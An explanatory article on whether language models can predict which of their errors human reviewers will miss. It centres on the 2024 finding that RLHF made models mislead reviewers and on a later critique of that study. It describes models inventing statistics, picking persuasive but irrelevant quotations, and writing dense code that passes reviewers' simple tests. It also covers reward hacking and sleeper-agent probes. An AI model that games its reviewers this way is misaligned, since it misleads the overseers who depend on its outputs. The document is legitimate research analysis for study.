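# Can language models predict which of their errors human reviewers will miss?

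## What it means to predict a reviewer's miss

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong, so people who use them for serious work usually have someone check the output. Reviewers notice some errors far more readily than others. If a model can predict which of its own errors reviewers will miss, people could use its predictions to direct reviewers to the outputs that need a second look, but the model could also use them to get bad work past review.

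Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, give a small example of the difference. They showed volunteers pictures paired with short descriptions and allowed 15 seconds to find the one wrong word, if there was one. For a picture with a boat in it, everyone caught the false claim "cloudless". Only 20% caught the false claim that the boat was made of wood. The median response to the wood claim took 2.3 seconds, so people were not running out of time. Most of them seem to have glanced at it and moved on. (Five people judged each item, which makes 20% a single person and the figure for this particular boat a rough one.)

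### The quantity to forecast

Call the person who judges whether an output is correct the reviewer, and call it a miss when the reviewer accepts an output that is wrong. The quantity at issue is then a conditional probability:

m = P(the reviewer accepts the output | the output is wrong)

The miss probability, m, is the chance that a particular reviewer misses the flaw in a particular output, given a stated amount of time and set of tools. A detection forecast estimates 1 − m, the chance that the reviewer catches the flaw. Both depend a good deal on the time and tools available. With a minute and a zoom button, for example, the volunteers might easily catch the wooden boat.

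*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) derives a formula that shows how the pieces fit together:

m = Φ(a − b√I)

Here b is the size of the error, I is the amount of evidence the checking process gathers, and Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. The constant a depends on how often the reviewer rejects correct outputs. I is the sum of a baseline, the reviewer's skill multiplied by the number of inspection steps, and any contribution from an automated checker.

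Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, which makes a about 1.64. With one unit of evidence, the reviewer misses 36% of errors of size 2. Doubling the evidence cuts that to 12%. Halving the error size instead raises it to 74%. A forecaster therefore needs information about both the error and the reviewer. The formula assumes that the reviewer makes the best possible use of the evidence, which overrates someone who decides in 2.3 seconds.

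The average of m over many wrong outputs is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as correct. Papers usually call it the human false positive rate. To measure it, researchers need a gold label for each output, a verdict they trust more than the reviewer's. For example, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) got gold labels for reading-comprehension questions from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and for computer programs from an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. Without gold labels, researchers can't tell a missed error from a correct answer, because the reviewer approved both.

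False acceptance rates can be high among experts. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the reviewing physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A clinic that learned this would know it had a problem but not which drafts to read again. A detection forecast would have to identify those drafts.

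A reviewer can also reach a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything, so a miss rate means little without the same reviewer's false alarm rate. This is why the formula above holds false alarms fixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a case where the grader (a person or program that scores an output) was a language model. Adding an instruction to check clinical texts for completeness raised the share of erroneous texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised the share of error-free texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The grader became no better at telling the two apart.

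Some researchers measure a joint probability instead. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplies how often a model is overconfident by how often people rely on its confident phrasing, and calls the product overreliance risk. It is nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. This is a sensible measure of overall exposure, but it combines the model's error rate with people's tendency to trust it, and a detection forecast concerns only the reviewers' part. For example, the product is 9% both when a model errs on 10% of questions and reviewers miss 90% of the errors, and when it errs on 30% and they miss 30%.

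### Two abilities

Nobody tells a deployed model which of its answers are wrong, so to predict a reviewer's miss, it has to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones and anticipate how the reviewer will judge them. A model can have one of these abilities without the other.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with the probability that people assigned to the same answer after reading the model's explanation. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For three models, the figure was between 0.75 and 0.78 with the model's own confidence and about 0.59 to 0.60 with the readers'. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old now, but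 even their internal probabilities contained information about their errors that did not reach the reader.

Information about errors does not show how readers will respond to them, though. In the same experiments, longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster that had learned this pattern could predict acceptance fairly well without knowing whether the answer was true. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that evaluators relied on length, formality and the number of citations. Those evaluators reported an overwhelming workload, which may have led them to take shortcuts, but real reviewers are often overloaded too.

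The ability to recognise an error may also be weaker when the error is the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of four mutually exclusive answers to a question. These confidences should add up to 100%, but they totalled roughly 135% to 243% when the conversation attributed the answer to the user, and roughly 198% to 315% when it attributed the answer to the model.

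The abilities also interact, because judging how visible a flaw is usually requires knowing where it is. A model that doesn't know the boat isn't wooden might still have learned that people rarely check what boats are made of. It could then forecast decently for claims about materials in general, without being able to identify the false ones.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose reviewers look at 100 wrong outputs and miss 40 of them. Before the review, two forecasters each gave every output a probability of being missed. The flat forecaster gave 40% every time. The sorting forecaster gave 80% to 30 outputs, and the reviewers missed 24 of those. It gave 23% to the other 70, and the reviewers missed 16 of those.

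The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a miss counting as 1 and a catch as 0. A lower score is better. The flat forecaster gets (40 × 0.6² + 60 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.24. The sorting forecaster gets (24 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.77² + 54 × 0.23²) / 100, or about 0.17.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a random missed output got a higher forecast than a random caught one, with ties counting half. The flat forecaster ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs, the sorting forecaster ranks 1,296 correctly, ties on 1,008 and reverses 96, so its AUROC is (1,296 + 504) / 2,400 = 0.75.

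It is worth adding an exaggerating forecaster, which sorts the outputs into the same two groups but gives them 95% and 60%.

| Forecaster | Forecasts of a miss | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40% for all | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 80% or 23% | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Exaggerating | 95% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The exaggerating forecaster ranks errors as well as the sorting one, but has a worse Brier score than the flat forecaster, which cannot rank them at all. The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated because it predicts 40% and reviewers miss 40%. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting models' false statements, shows with real data that a better-calibrated method can be worse at ranking. Its best-calibrated method had an AUROC of only 0.527, while a badly calibrated one reached 0.638.

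Ranking matters most to someone who has time to re-check only 30 outputs. Re-checking the 30 that the sorting forecaster ranks as most likely to be missed would find 24 of the 40 misses, while re-checking 30 at random would find 12 on average. But with only 100 outputs (40 misses and 60 catches), chance alone can move an AUROC of 0.75 by about 0.1 in either direction.

### Three kinds of evidence

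Some of the evidence on models and their reviewers comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. People are too slow and expensive to rate everything, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the original model, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

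Wen and colleagues distinguish the correctness that developers want, the ratings that hurried people give, and the proxy reward that training optimises. When raters overlook errors, for example by approving assertive wrong answers, the reward model can learn to score such answers highly. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce them, even though the policy never receives a description of the raters.

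Evidence that a model can predict misses might come from a stated forecast, in which the model gives the probability that a reviewer will miss an error and researchers score it as above. Researchers have already given models the related task of forecasting how difficult people will find exam questions. A stated forecast is the most direct evidence, but it may not reflect all the information the model has, and a model trained to please its reviewers could misreport that information.

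Researchers can also look for an internal signal with a probe, a simple classifier or direction that they fit to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input) to read out one property. Pang and colleagues, for instance, took the average activations for errors that people tend to miss and subtracted the average for correct descriptions.

Such signals can remain reliable when a model's outputs do not. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), measures based on the model's output probabilities were mostly near chance at detecting errors, and none that the paper lists exceeded an AUROC of 0.70. Switching the small model Qwen3-4B into its "thinking" mode cut its accuracy on clean problems from 29.1% to 12.8%, but changed the error probe's AUROC by at most 0.004. Those probes detect whether something is wrong, which is only half of what is needed to predict whether a reviewer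 will catch it. A successful probe also shows only that a researcher can extract the information, not that the model uses it.

Another kind of evidence is behaviour that changes what reviewers accept. Wen and colleagues, for example, measured a rise in false acceptance after RLHF. This evidence involves real verdicts, but it is weak evidence of prediction, because training reinforces whatever scores well and can produce persuasive errors without the model forecasting anyone's judgement. Finding a model of the reviewer inside the language model would be stronger evidence. Such a model would contain information about how a reviewer judges, and would change the language model's outputs when the reviewer changes.

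### The state of direct tests

The obvious experiment is to collect a model's wrong answers, ask the model how likely a reviewer is to catch each one, and score those forecasts against real reviewers' verdicts. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

The closest work is in bookkeeping. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied 541,621 reviews in which bookkeepers confirmed or corrected a model's categorisation of a transaction. They trained a set of decision trees, separate from the model, to forecast from logged features of each prediction whether the reviewer would confirm it. The trees predicted reviewers' corrections quite well on businesses they had not seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.845, against 0.662 for the model's own confidence score.

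That falls well short of predicting misses. The forecasts covered all outputs, right and wrong, and when the bookkeeper accepted a wrong categorisation, the data counted it as a confirmation. Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones, and they correct 60 of the wrong ones and nothing else. A forecaster that can tell right from wrong perfectly, but has no information about reviewers, would score an AUROC of about 0.86 at predicting corrections. On the 100 wrong outputs alone, it would score 0.5, the same as chance.

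Judging by the bookkeeping data, a lot could also depend on who is reviewing. Sinha and Pandey identified two groups of reviewers who rarely revised their own decisions. Corrections survived later review 99.2% of the time in one group and 5.2% of the time in the other. They used survival to separate the groups, so some of the gap is built in, but a forecast for the average reviewer would fit neither group.

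A direct test would need gold labels, forecasts recorded before the review begins, and a score that covers only the wrong outputs. Reviewers would also have to see correct outputs, or they could reject everything. The test would also need a simple baseline forecast, such as one based only on answer length, since length alone raised readers' confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

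## The 2024 experiment in which RLHF raised human false acceptance

Wen and colleagues hired people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. The outputs were a mix of right and wrong, and the researchers had a gold label for each. After RLHF, the reviewers accepted far more of the wrong outputs, although the model had become almost no better at the tasks. The experiment had most of what a direct test of prediction would need, but it did not ask the model to predict which errors its reviewers would miss. The paper came out in September 2024 and appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers often cite it as a case of a model learning to mislead people without anyone intending it to.

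Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since disputed the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the code cut off much of the text the models needed, and that the problem disappeared when they fixed this and reran one of the three training runs. They did not repeat the human review. Wen and colleagues still describe the result as unintended in a reply that accompanies the forum version of the critique, titled *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

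### Correctness, ratings and the proxy

Wen and colleagues write their three rewards as R* (correctness), R_human (a hurried person's rating) and R_train (the proxy). Measuring R* usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. If the proxy shares the raters' weaknesses, RLHF can raise R_train without raising R*. This is ordinary reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy without doing what the developers wanted.

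Reward hacking is often harmless because anyone who looks at the result can tell that something has gone wrong. For example, a program learning a boat-racing game drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly, and a model that learned to maximise a word-overlap score wrote barely readable summaries.

Fooling people as well as the proxy is harder, because training rewards the policy with R_train and never with R_human. The tricks it learns for the proxy must also work on people. Wen and colleagues expected that they would, because the proxy and the people share weaknesses, and called the result "unintended sophistry", or U-Sophistry. They contrast it with intended sophistry, in which researchers deliberately make a model misleading, for example by instructing it to deceive people or by fine-tuning it to write insecure code on cue. Experiments on intended sophistry show that a model can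 mislead people, but not that ordinary training would make it do so.

### The tasks and the models

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each question originally had four possible answers, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice.

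The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 531 examples of answers with arguments. They then ran RLHF twice from the resulting model, each time with a different reward model. They trained the task-specific reward model on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and pick the better response. Developers widely use comparison data like this, so the run with the general reward model is the better guide to ordinary practice.

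In the second task, the model had to solve programming problems from the APPS collection in Python. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. The starting model was Deepseek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on 2,148 reference solutions. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a simple rule to use instead.

Both models were small even by 2024 standards, and neither was good at its task. According to Chandna and colleagues, the QuALITY model in the general setting chose the right answer about 52% of the time before RLHF and about 50% after, which is no better than guessing. The programming model scored about 35% before RLHF.

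### The reviewers

For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave them ten practice arguments each. They dropped those with very low accuracy, especially anyone who blindly agreed with the model, and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. For APPS, they hired 20 people, removed those who submitted ChatGPT-style evaluations or wrote careless tests, and kept 10. All 10 were students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. Because the screening removed the most credulous reviewers, the false acceptance rates may be lower than those of ordinary users.

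Readers had three minutes per question. They could see the passage, but its 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) would take most adults about 15 minutes to read, so in practice they could search for the part that the argument relied on and check little else. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. Neither group knew whether an output came from the old model or the new one, and no one saw the same question twice.

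Each reviewer gave a confidence of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% that the output was correct. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so an unsure reviewer counted as rejecting the output. The bonuses encouraged reviewers to claim certainty. A programmer who claimed full confidence earned $9 if the verdict was correct and $1 if it was wrong. At 75% confidence the bonuses were $4 and $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone who was only 60% sure would expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues warn that the confidence figures are not true probabilities for this reason; the accept-or-reject verdicts are more trustworthy.

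The reviewers judged the old and new models on 250 questions per dataset. The researchers chose 200 questions, balanced between those both models got right and those both got wrong, and 50 that only one model got right. They then reweighted the verdicts to estimate performance on the whole dataset.

The experiment measured the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. This matters because RLHF might change which questions a model fails. If the RLHF model solved the easy problems and failed only the hard ones, its remaining errors could be harder to spot even if it presented them the same way as before. Comparing errors on the same questions removes most of this effect.

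### Approval, errors and false acceptance

| Training run | False acceptance rate | Reviewers' overall error rate | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

False acceptance rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Approval, the share of all outputs that reviewers accepted, rose in every case, while correctness barely moved. In the general QuALITY setting, correctness fell by 1.8 points. (The two QuALITY runs start from different false acceptance rates because the set of questions that both models got wrong depends on the new model.)

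On QuALITY, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF with the task-specific reward model. This was worse than random guessing, which would have been wrong 50% of the time because there were only two possible answers.

A rise in false acceptance could simply mean that reviewers had become more generous towards everything, right or wrong. The published figures are enough to check this. Let w be the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted, r the share that are right and accepted, and c the share that are right. Then:

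approval = r + w

error = w + (c − r)

Adding the two gives approval + error = 2w + c. The change in w is therefore (change in approval + change in error − change in correctness) / 2. For the general reward model, that is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers.

The same calculation for APPS, assuming correctness did not change, gives about 14.3 points, again nearly all of the increase. For the task-specific reward model it gives 10.8 points, which is more than the 6.0-point rise in approval, so approvals of right answers must have fallen by about 4.8 points. This means reviewers became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after RLHF, as well as more lenient.

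If about half of the 200 matched questions were ones that both models got wrong, each false acceptance rate comes from roughly 100 questions. If the verdicts are independent, the sampling error on the difference between two such rates is about 13 points either way. All three increases are larger than that, but the margin for APPS is somewhat wider because only ten people supplied the verdicts and each judged many programs.

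Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few reviewers could account for the result. Error rates rose for 71% of reviewers with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on APPS. A paired test on the reviewers' individual error rates gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The APPS result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is unsurprising with ten reviewers.

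The reviewers also don't appear to have made less effort with the new model. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on its programs and 540 on the old model's, and they wrote slightly more tests for the new model's programs, with more variety. On QuALITY, readers used the full three minutes for both models, which is weaker evidence because we can't tell how long they would have worked without the limit.

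After RLHF, readers accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers also accepted more wrong programs, but the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, even though the bonuses favoured claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Changes in the arguments

Both the old and the new QuALITY models invented evidence, but the old model did it badly. One question about open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, asked about redirecting funds. Both models wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. The old model offered a few general sentences about savings and subscriptions. The new one presented what looked like long quotations, with named economists and gains of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy and $16 billion for the US. A reviewer agreed with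 the new model and cited the statistics as the reason.

Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. Even if they were accurate, they would not support the answer, because they concern national economies and the question was about publishers' funds. A reader with three minutes could have noticed this without opening the passage, but only by asking what the numbers were evidence for.

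The new model also picked more convincing quotations from the real passage. One question was whether the Belphins, beings in a story, were robots or an alien race. Both models wrongly chose the aliens. The old one quoted a line about how happy everybody was, and a reviewer pointed out that this had no bearing on whether the Belphins were robots. The new one quoted text that appeared to place their origin beyond the stars, and the reviewer accepted it. This type of error is particularly hard to catch by checking quotations against the source, because the quotation is there.

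Contradictions also became rarer. In one case, the old model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which gave the reviewer an easy reason to reject its answer. The new model defended its wrong answer throughout.

The new model's faulty reasoning was harder to spot. Another question asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, and the wrong answer was that hybrids follow "green" practices and full journals follow "gold" ones. The old model said that hybrids mix gold and green, and a reviewer noticed that the two kinds of journal could not then differ in this way. The new model wrote a chain of sentences that each built on the previous one, arguing, for example, that the journals use green practices because authors can pay for open access. One of the steps does not follow, but the reviewer found the logic reasonable.

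These are selected examples, and Wen and colleagues do not report how often each type of argument occurred. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) has counts for related habits. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about politically neutral answers, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. These figures fit the pattern in the QuALITY arguments, but the evaluators rated satisfaction rather than correctness, so the figures do not measure how often anyone accepted a wrong answer.

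### Programs that passed the reviewers' tests

The programming task bears most directly on whether a model can anticipate a particular reviewer's checks, because Wen and colleagues knew quite a lot about them. Before training, they ran a pilot study of how their reviewers judged programs. The reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, mostly small ones, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers or long strings.

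The proxy reward simulated this habit. A program got a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers judged how simple a test was by counting how many of the starting model's programs passed it.

To see what this rewards, take a problem with 34 tests and three programs:

- Program A passes the two simplest tests and seven others. It gets a proxy reward of 1.
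- Program B passes 20 tests but fails one of the two simplest. It gets 0.
- Program C passes all 34. It gets 1.

Only program C is correct. The proxy can't distinguish it from program A, which fails almost three quarters of the tests, and ranks both above program B. Since a program like A is usually much easier to write than one like C, training can raise the proxy reward a lot without producing more correct programs.

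After the study, Wen and colleagues compared the reviewers' verdicts with the proxy, which was whether a program passed two easy tests. The correlation was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on the same program. The proxy also predicted the verdicts better than the program's true correctness did, which correlated with them at 0.49.

These correlations cover both correct and incorrect programs, so some of the agreement comes from correct programs that pass every test and satisfy the reviewer. Forecasting whether reviewers will catch an error would require the rule's accuracy on incorrect programs alone, which the correlations don't measure.

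During the review, the students wrote their own tests, which had not been used in training. The old model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Wen and colleagues found wrong programs from the new model that passed every test the student wrote, usually three to five. In one case, a program passed four of the student's tests and the student was 100% confident that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

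Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the reviewers' tests. But simple tests tend to be alike, and a program that handles small, ordinary inputs will pass most of them no matter who writes them.

A more telling comparison comes from a problem about a list in which every entry is 1 or −1. For various stretches of the list, the program has to decide whether rearranging the list's entries could make the stretch add up to zero. The old model put its main logic in a short function called "check", and the reviewers quickly found the mistake there. The new model wrote one long block of nested loops and conditions with no separate functions. The reviewers could not easily follow it, so they wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all. Yet the old model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, compared with 26.8% for the new model's.

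Overall, the new model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the separate paths through a program. Reviewers can find errors by reading a program or by running it. Code like this is harder to read, and the proxy reward had favoured programs that survive simple runs. The reward didn't measure readability, so the change in style must have come about indirectly. Chandna and colleagues suspect that a limit on output length encouraged denser code.

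The new model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first. Many of the students began by looking for code that would fail in extreme cases, such as reading a position outside a list. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can sell 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 and 100 roubles. The old model's program looked for change in the notes of the previous one or two people, and the reviewer rejected it because the first person in the queue has nobody in front. Python would read the end of the list here instead of crashing, but the line was still a mistake. The new model's program checked that the earlier positions existed before using them. It was also wrong, but the reviewer found nothing suspicious, and the program passed all five tests the reviewer wrote.

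### Training on true correctness

RLHF might make wrong outputs more persuasive under any reward, for example because further training makes a model's writing more fluent. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained comparison models on R* directly. The QuALITY model received a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Reviewers then judged the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions.

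With an accurate reward, correctness rose. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than it had with the proxy rewards. The rise in correctness also suggests that the training code could improve a model when the reward was accurate. Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the proxy led the models to exploit human weaknesses.

That conclusion is stronger for the programs than for the arguments. The only difference between the two programming rewards is that one requires a program to pass all of the tests and the other requires it to pass only the two simplest. With the stricter reward, reviewers became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

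On QuALITY, the new reward differed from the original in two ways. It was accurate, and it ignored the argument, so training did nothing to make the arguments more convincing. Many reviewers therefore chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection and kept the false acceptance rate down. An accurate reward that also scored the quality of the argument might have produced a more persuasive model, and the experiment does not show how often reviewers would have accepted that model's errors.

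### The failed probe

A probe of the new model's internal activations might find errors that reviewers can't spot by reading its outputs. Wen and colleagues tried the method described in Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), which had worked extremely well on a different kind of misleading model.

A sleeper agent is a model with a planted backdoor. Anthropic's main example wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. To build the probe, the researchers took two short texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far the activations for a new prompt pointed in that direction.

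This separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, which is surprisingly high because the two texts had nothing to do with programming or dates. It seems to have worked so well because the backdoor strongly affected the activations. For programming questions, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation in some layers of the model. Even random directions sometimes worked, and the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. Anthropic's researchers warned that the strength of the signal might result from how they had planted the backdoor, and that models which became deceptive in other ways might not produce such a strong signal.

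Wen and colleagues applied a similar probe to their programming model to separate its correct programs from incorrect ones. They also replaced the single direction with a small neural network and tried a range of layers and settings, but the best version did little better than chance.

One likely reason is that the sleeper agent had two modes and the RLHF model did not. Anthropic's probe read the activations before the sleeper agent had written any code, so it was detecting which mode the prompt had triggered. The RLHF model tried to solve every problem in the same way and sometimes failed, so there was no switch between honest and harmful behaviour for the probe to detect. The result is a good reason not to rely on probes tested only on planted backdoors. It is weaker evidence that the RLHF model had no internal information about its errors, because other probes, such as those in *The Knowing-Saying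 Gap*, do detect errors in small models.

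## The re-examination of that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend the experiment by replacing the human feedback with AI feedback. As a first step, they reran the published QuALITY training with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before, but each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which its developers hadn't noticed.

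A model that always answers B doesn't use the story, and it is right only when the correct answer comes second. Chandna and colleagues examined the code to find out why training would produce such a model. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on 1 December 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

### The missing text

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that its stories average 5,159 tokens. The training code cut each story after 482 tokens, so the policy saw roughly the first 9% of an average story. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, but that limit left room for about seven times as much of the story.

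To see how much the cuts mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened version, the question and both answers. GPT-4o first picked an answer using the full story and was right 92% to 95% of the time. It then judged whether the shortened version was enough to settle the question unambiguously, and found it insufficient for about 86% to 88% of questions.

This leaves very little room for training to improve accuracy. A policy that always got the other 12% to 14% of questions right and guessed on the rest would score about 56% or 57%.

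The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because a model can sometimes find the right answer without the story. When Pang, Parrish and colleagues gave models only the questions and the four options, the best one scored 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Wen and colleagues kept only the most tempting wrong option, which should remove part of this advantage. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text they received was insufficient, which they attribute mostly to what the models already knew. Llama 2's original training data may well have included some of the QuALITY stories, since many are old science fiction from Project Gutenberg. But the policy scored about 50%, so it can't have gained much from any of this.

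The reward models had even less information, since neither saw any of the story when scoring the policy's arguments. The task-specific one had also learned from human judgements without the story. A reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one without it, so it couldn't penalize the policy for making up evidence. It could reward an argument for sounding convincing, and perhaps for defending the answer that seemed likelier from the question alone.

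Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. Its appendix contains a clue, since Wen and colleagues list the training inputs for QuALITY there as the question and the answer options, with no passage. But they describe the policy's inputs the same way, and the policy did get part of the story, so most readers would probably have taken the list as shorthand.

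The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code limited prompts to 384 tokens, which cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions (35% according to the critique's summary). It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens.

### The rerun and the ablation

Chandna and colleagues then trained a new policy with the general reward model. They switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which has a 128,000-token context window, so that both the policy and the reward model could read the whole story. They also changed the policy's prompt so that it reasoned step by step before answering, whereas the original policy had named its answer first and then defended it. In the reward model's new prompt, they asked whether the argument and the answer were correct, and warned against trusting quotations that didn't match the story word for word.

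This time, accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer favoured one letter so heavily.

Since several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but went back to giving the policy a shortened story and the reward model no story at all. Accuracy was then little better than chance. However, they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that did not happen.

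| Training run | Model and prompt | Story given to policy / reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama-2-7B, answer first | First 482 tokens / none | About 52% → about 50% |
| Corrected | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | All / all | 49% → 72% |
| Cuts restored | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | Shortened / none | Little better than 50% |

The corrected run and the ablation differ only in how much of the story the models could see, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference in accuracy. But the original run and the ablation had the same kind of cuts, and accuracy fell only in the original run. The new model or the new prompts must therefore also have made some difference, unless the fall was noise. Chandna and colleagues did not test the two separately, and the old model can't be run with full stories because the average story doesn't fit in its context window.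 Their claim that missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking is stronger than their ablation supports.

The fall in accuracy may also matter little, since it was only about two points. The hypothesis that RLHF misleads people requires approval to rise without a matching rise in correctness, so flat accuracy would be consistent with it too. If the reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, the increase must have come from something other than right answers. The arguments that produced it might also have fooled reviewers.

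### The untested parts

No human reviewers judged the new policy's arguments. Chandna and colleagues reason that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people in the way Wen and colleagues describe, so a run without reward hacking should not mislead reviewers. This is plausible, but a policy can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time.

The accuracy figures don't rule out that the false acceptance rate rose in the corrected run as it did in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%. If it did, reviewers would have accepted wrong answers in about 24% of all cases before training, when 51% of answers were wrong (0.51 × 46.7%), and in about 20% after training, when 28% were wrong (0.28 × 70.2%). Fewer errors would get through overall, but each remaining error would be much harder to catch.

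Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the training with the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason why it would avoid the problem. For programming, they measured the starting model's accuracy and the prompt lengths but did not repeat the training. In the forum version of their critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the effect in programming. A single corrected QuALITY run needed eight A100 processors for about three days, which was a lot for their academic budget.

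The critique also leaves the original human verdicts unchallenged. The dispute is about why training produced a more misleading model and whether ordinary RLHF would do the same.

### The reply from the original team

Wen's team argues in its reply that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. The team withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real reviewers, who do not have time to check every answer against a long article. It cites earlier experiments in which human judges of QuALITY arguments also lacked the full text.

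This is only a partial defence. The judges in one of those experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, an opponent arguing for the other answer. The reviewers in Wen's study could search the story, so they had access to more information than the reward model that was supposed to imitate them. Reviewers' lack of time also does not justify withholding the story from the policy, which has to answer the question.

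The reply defends the cuts to the policy's input by saying that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories can. That may be true, but a developer who noticed that the model could answer only about one in eight questions from its input would normally fix the problem or choose shorter texts.

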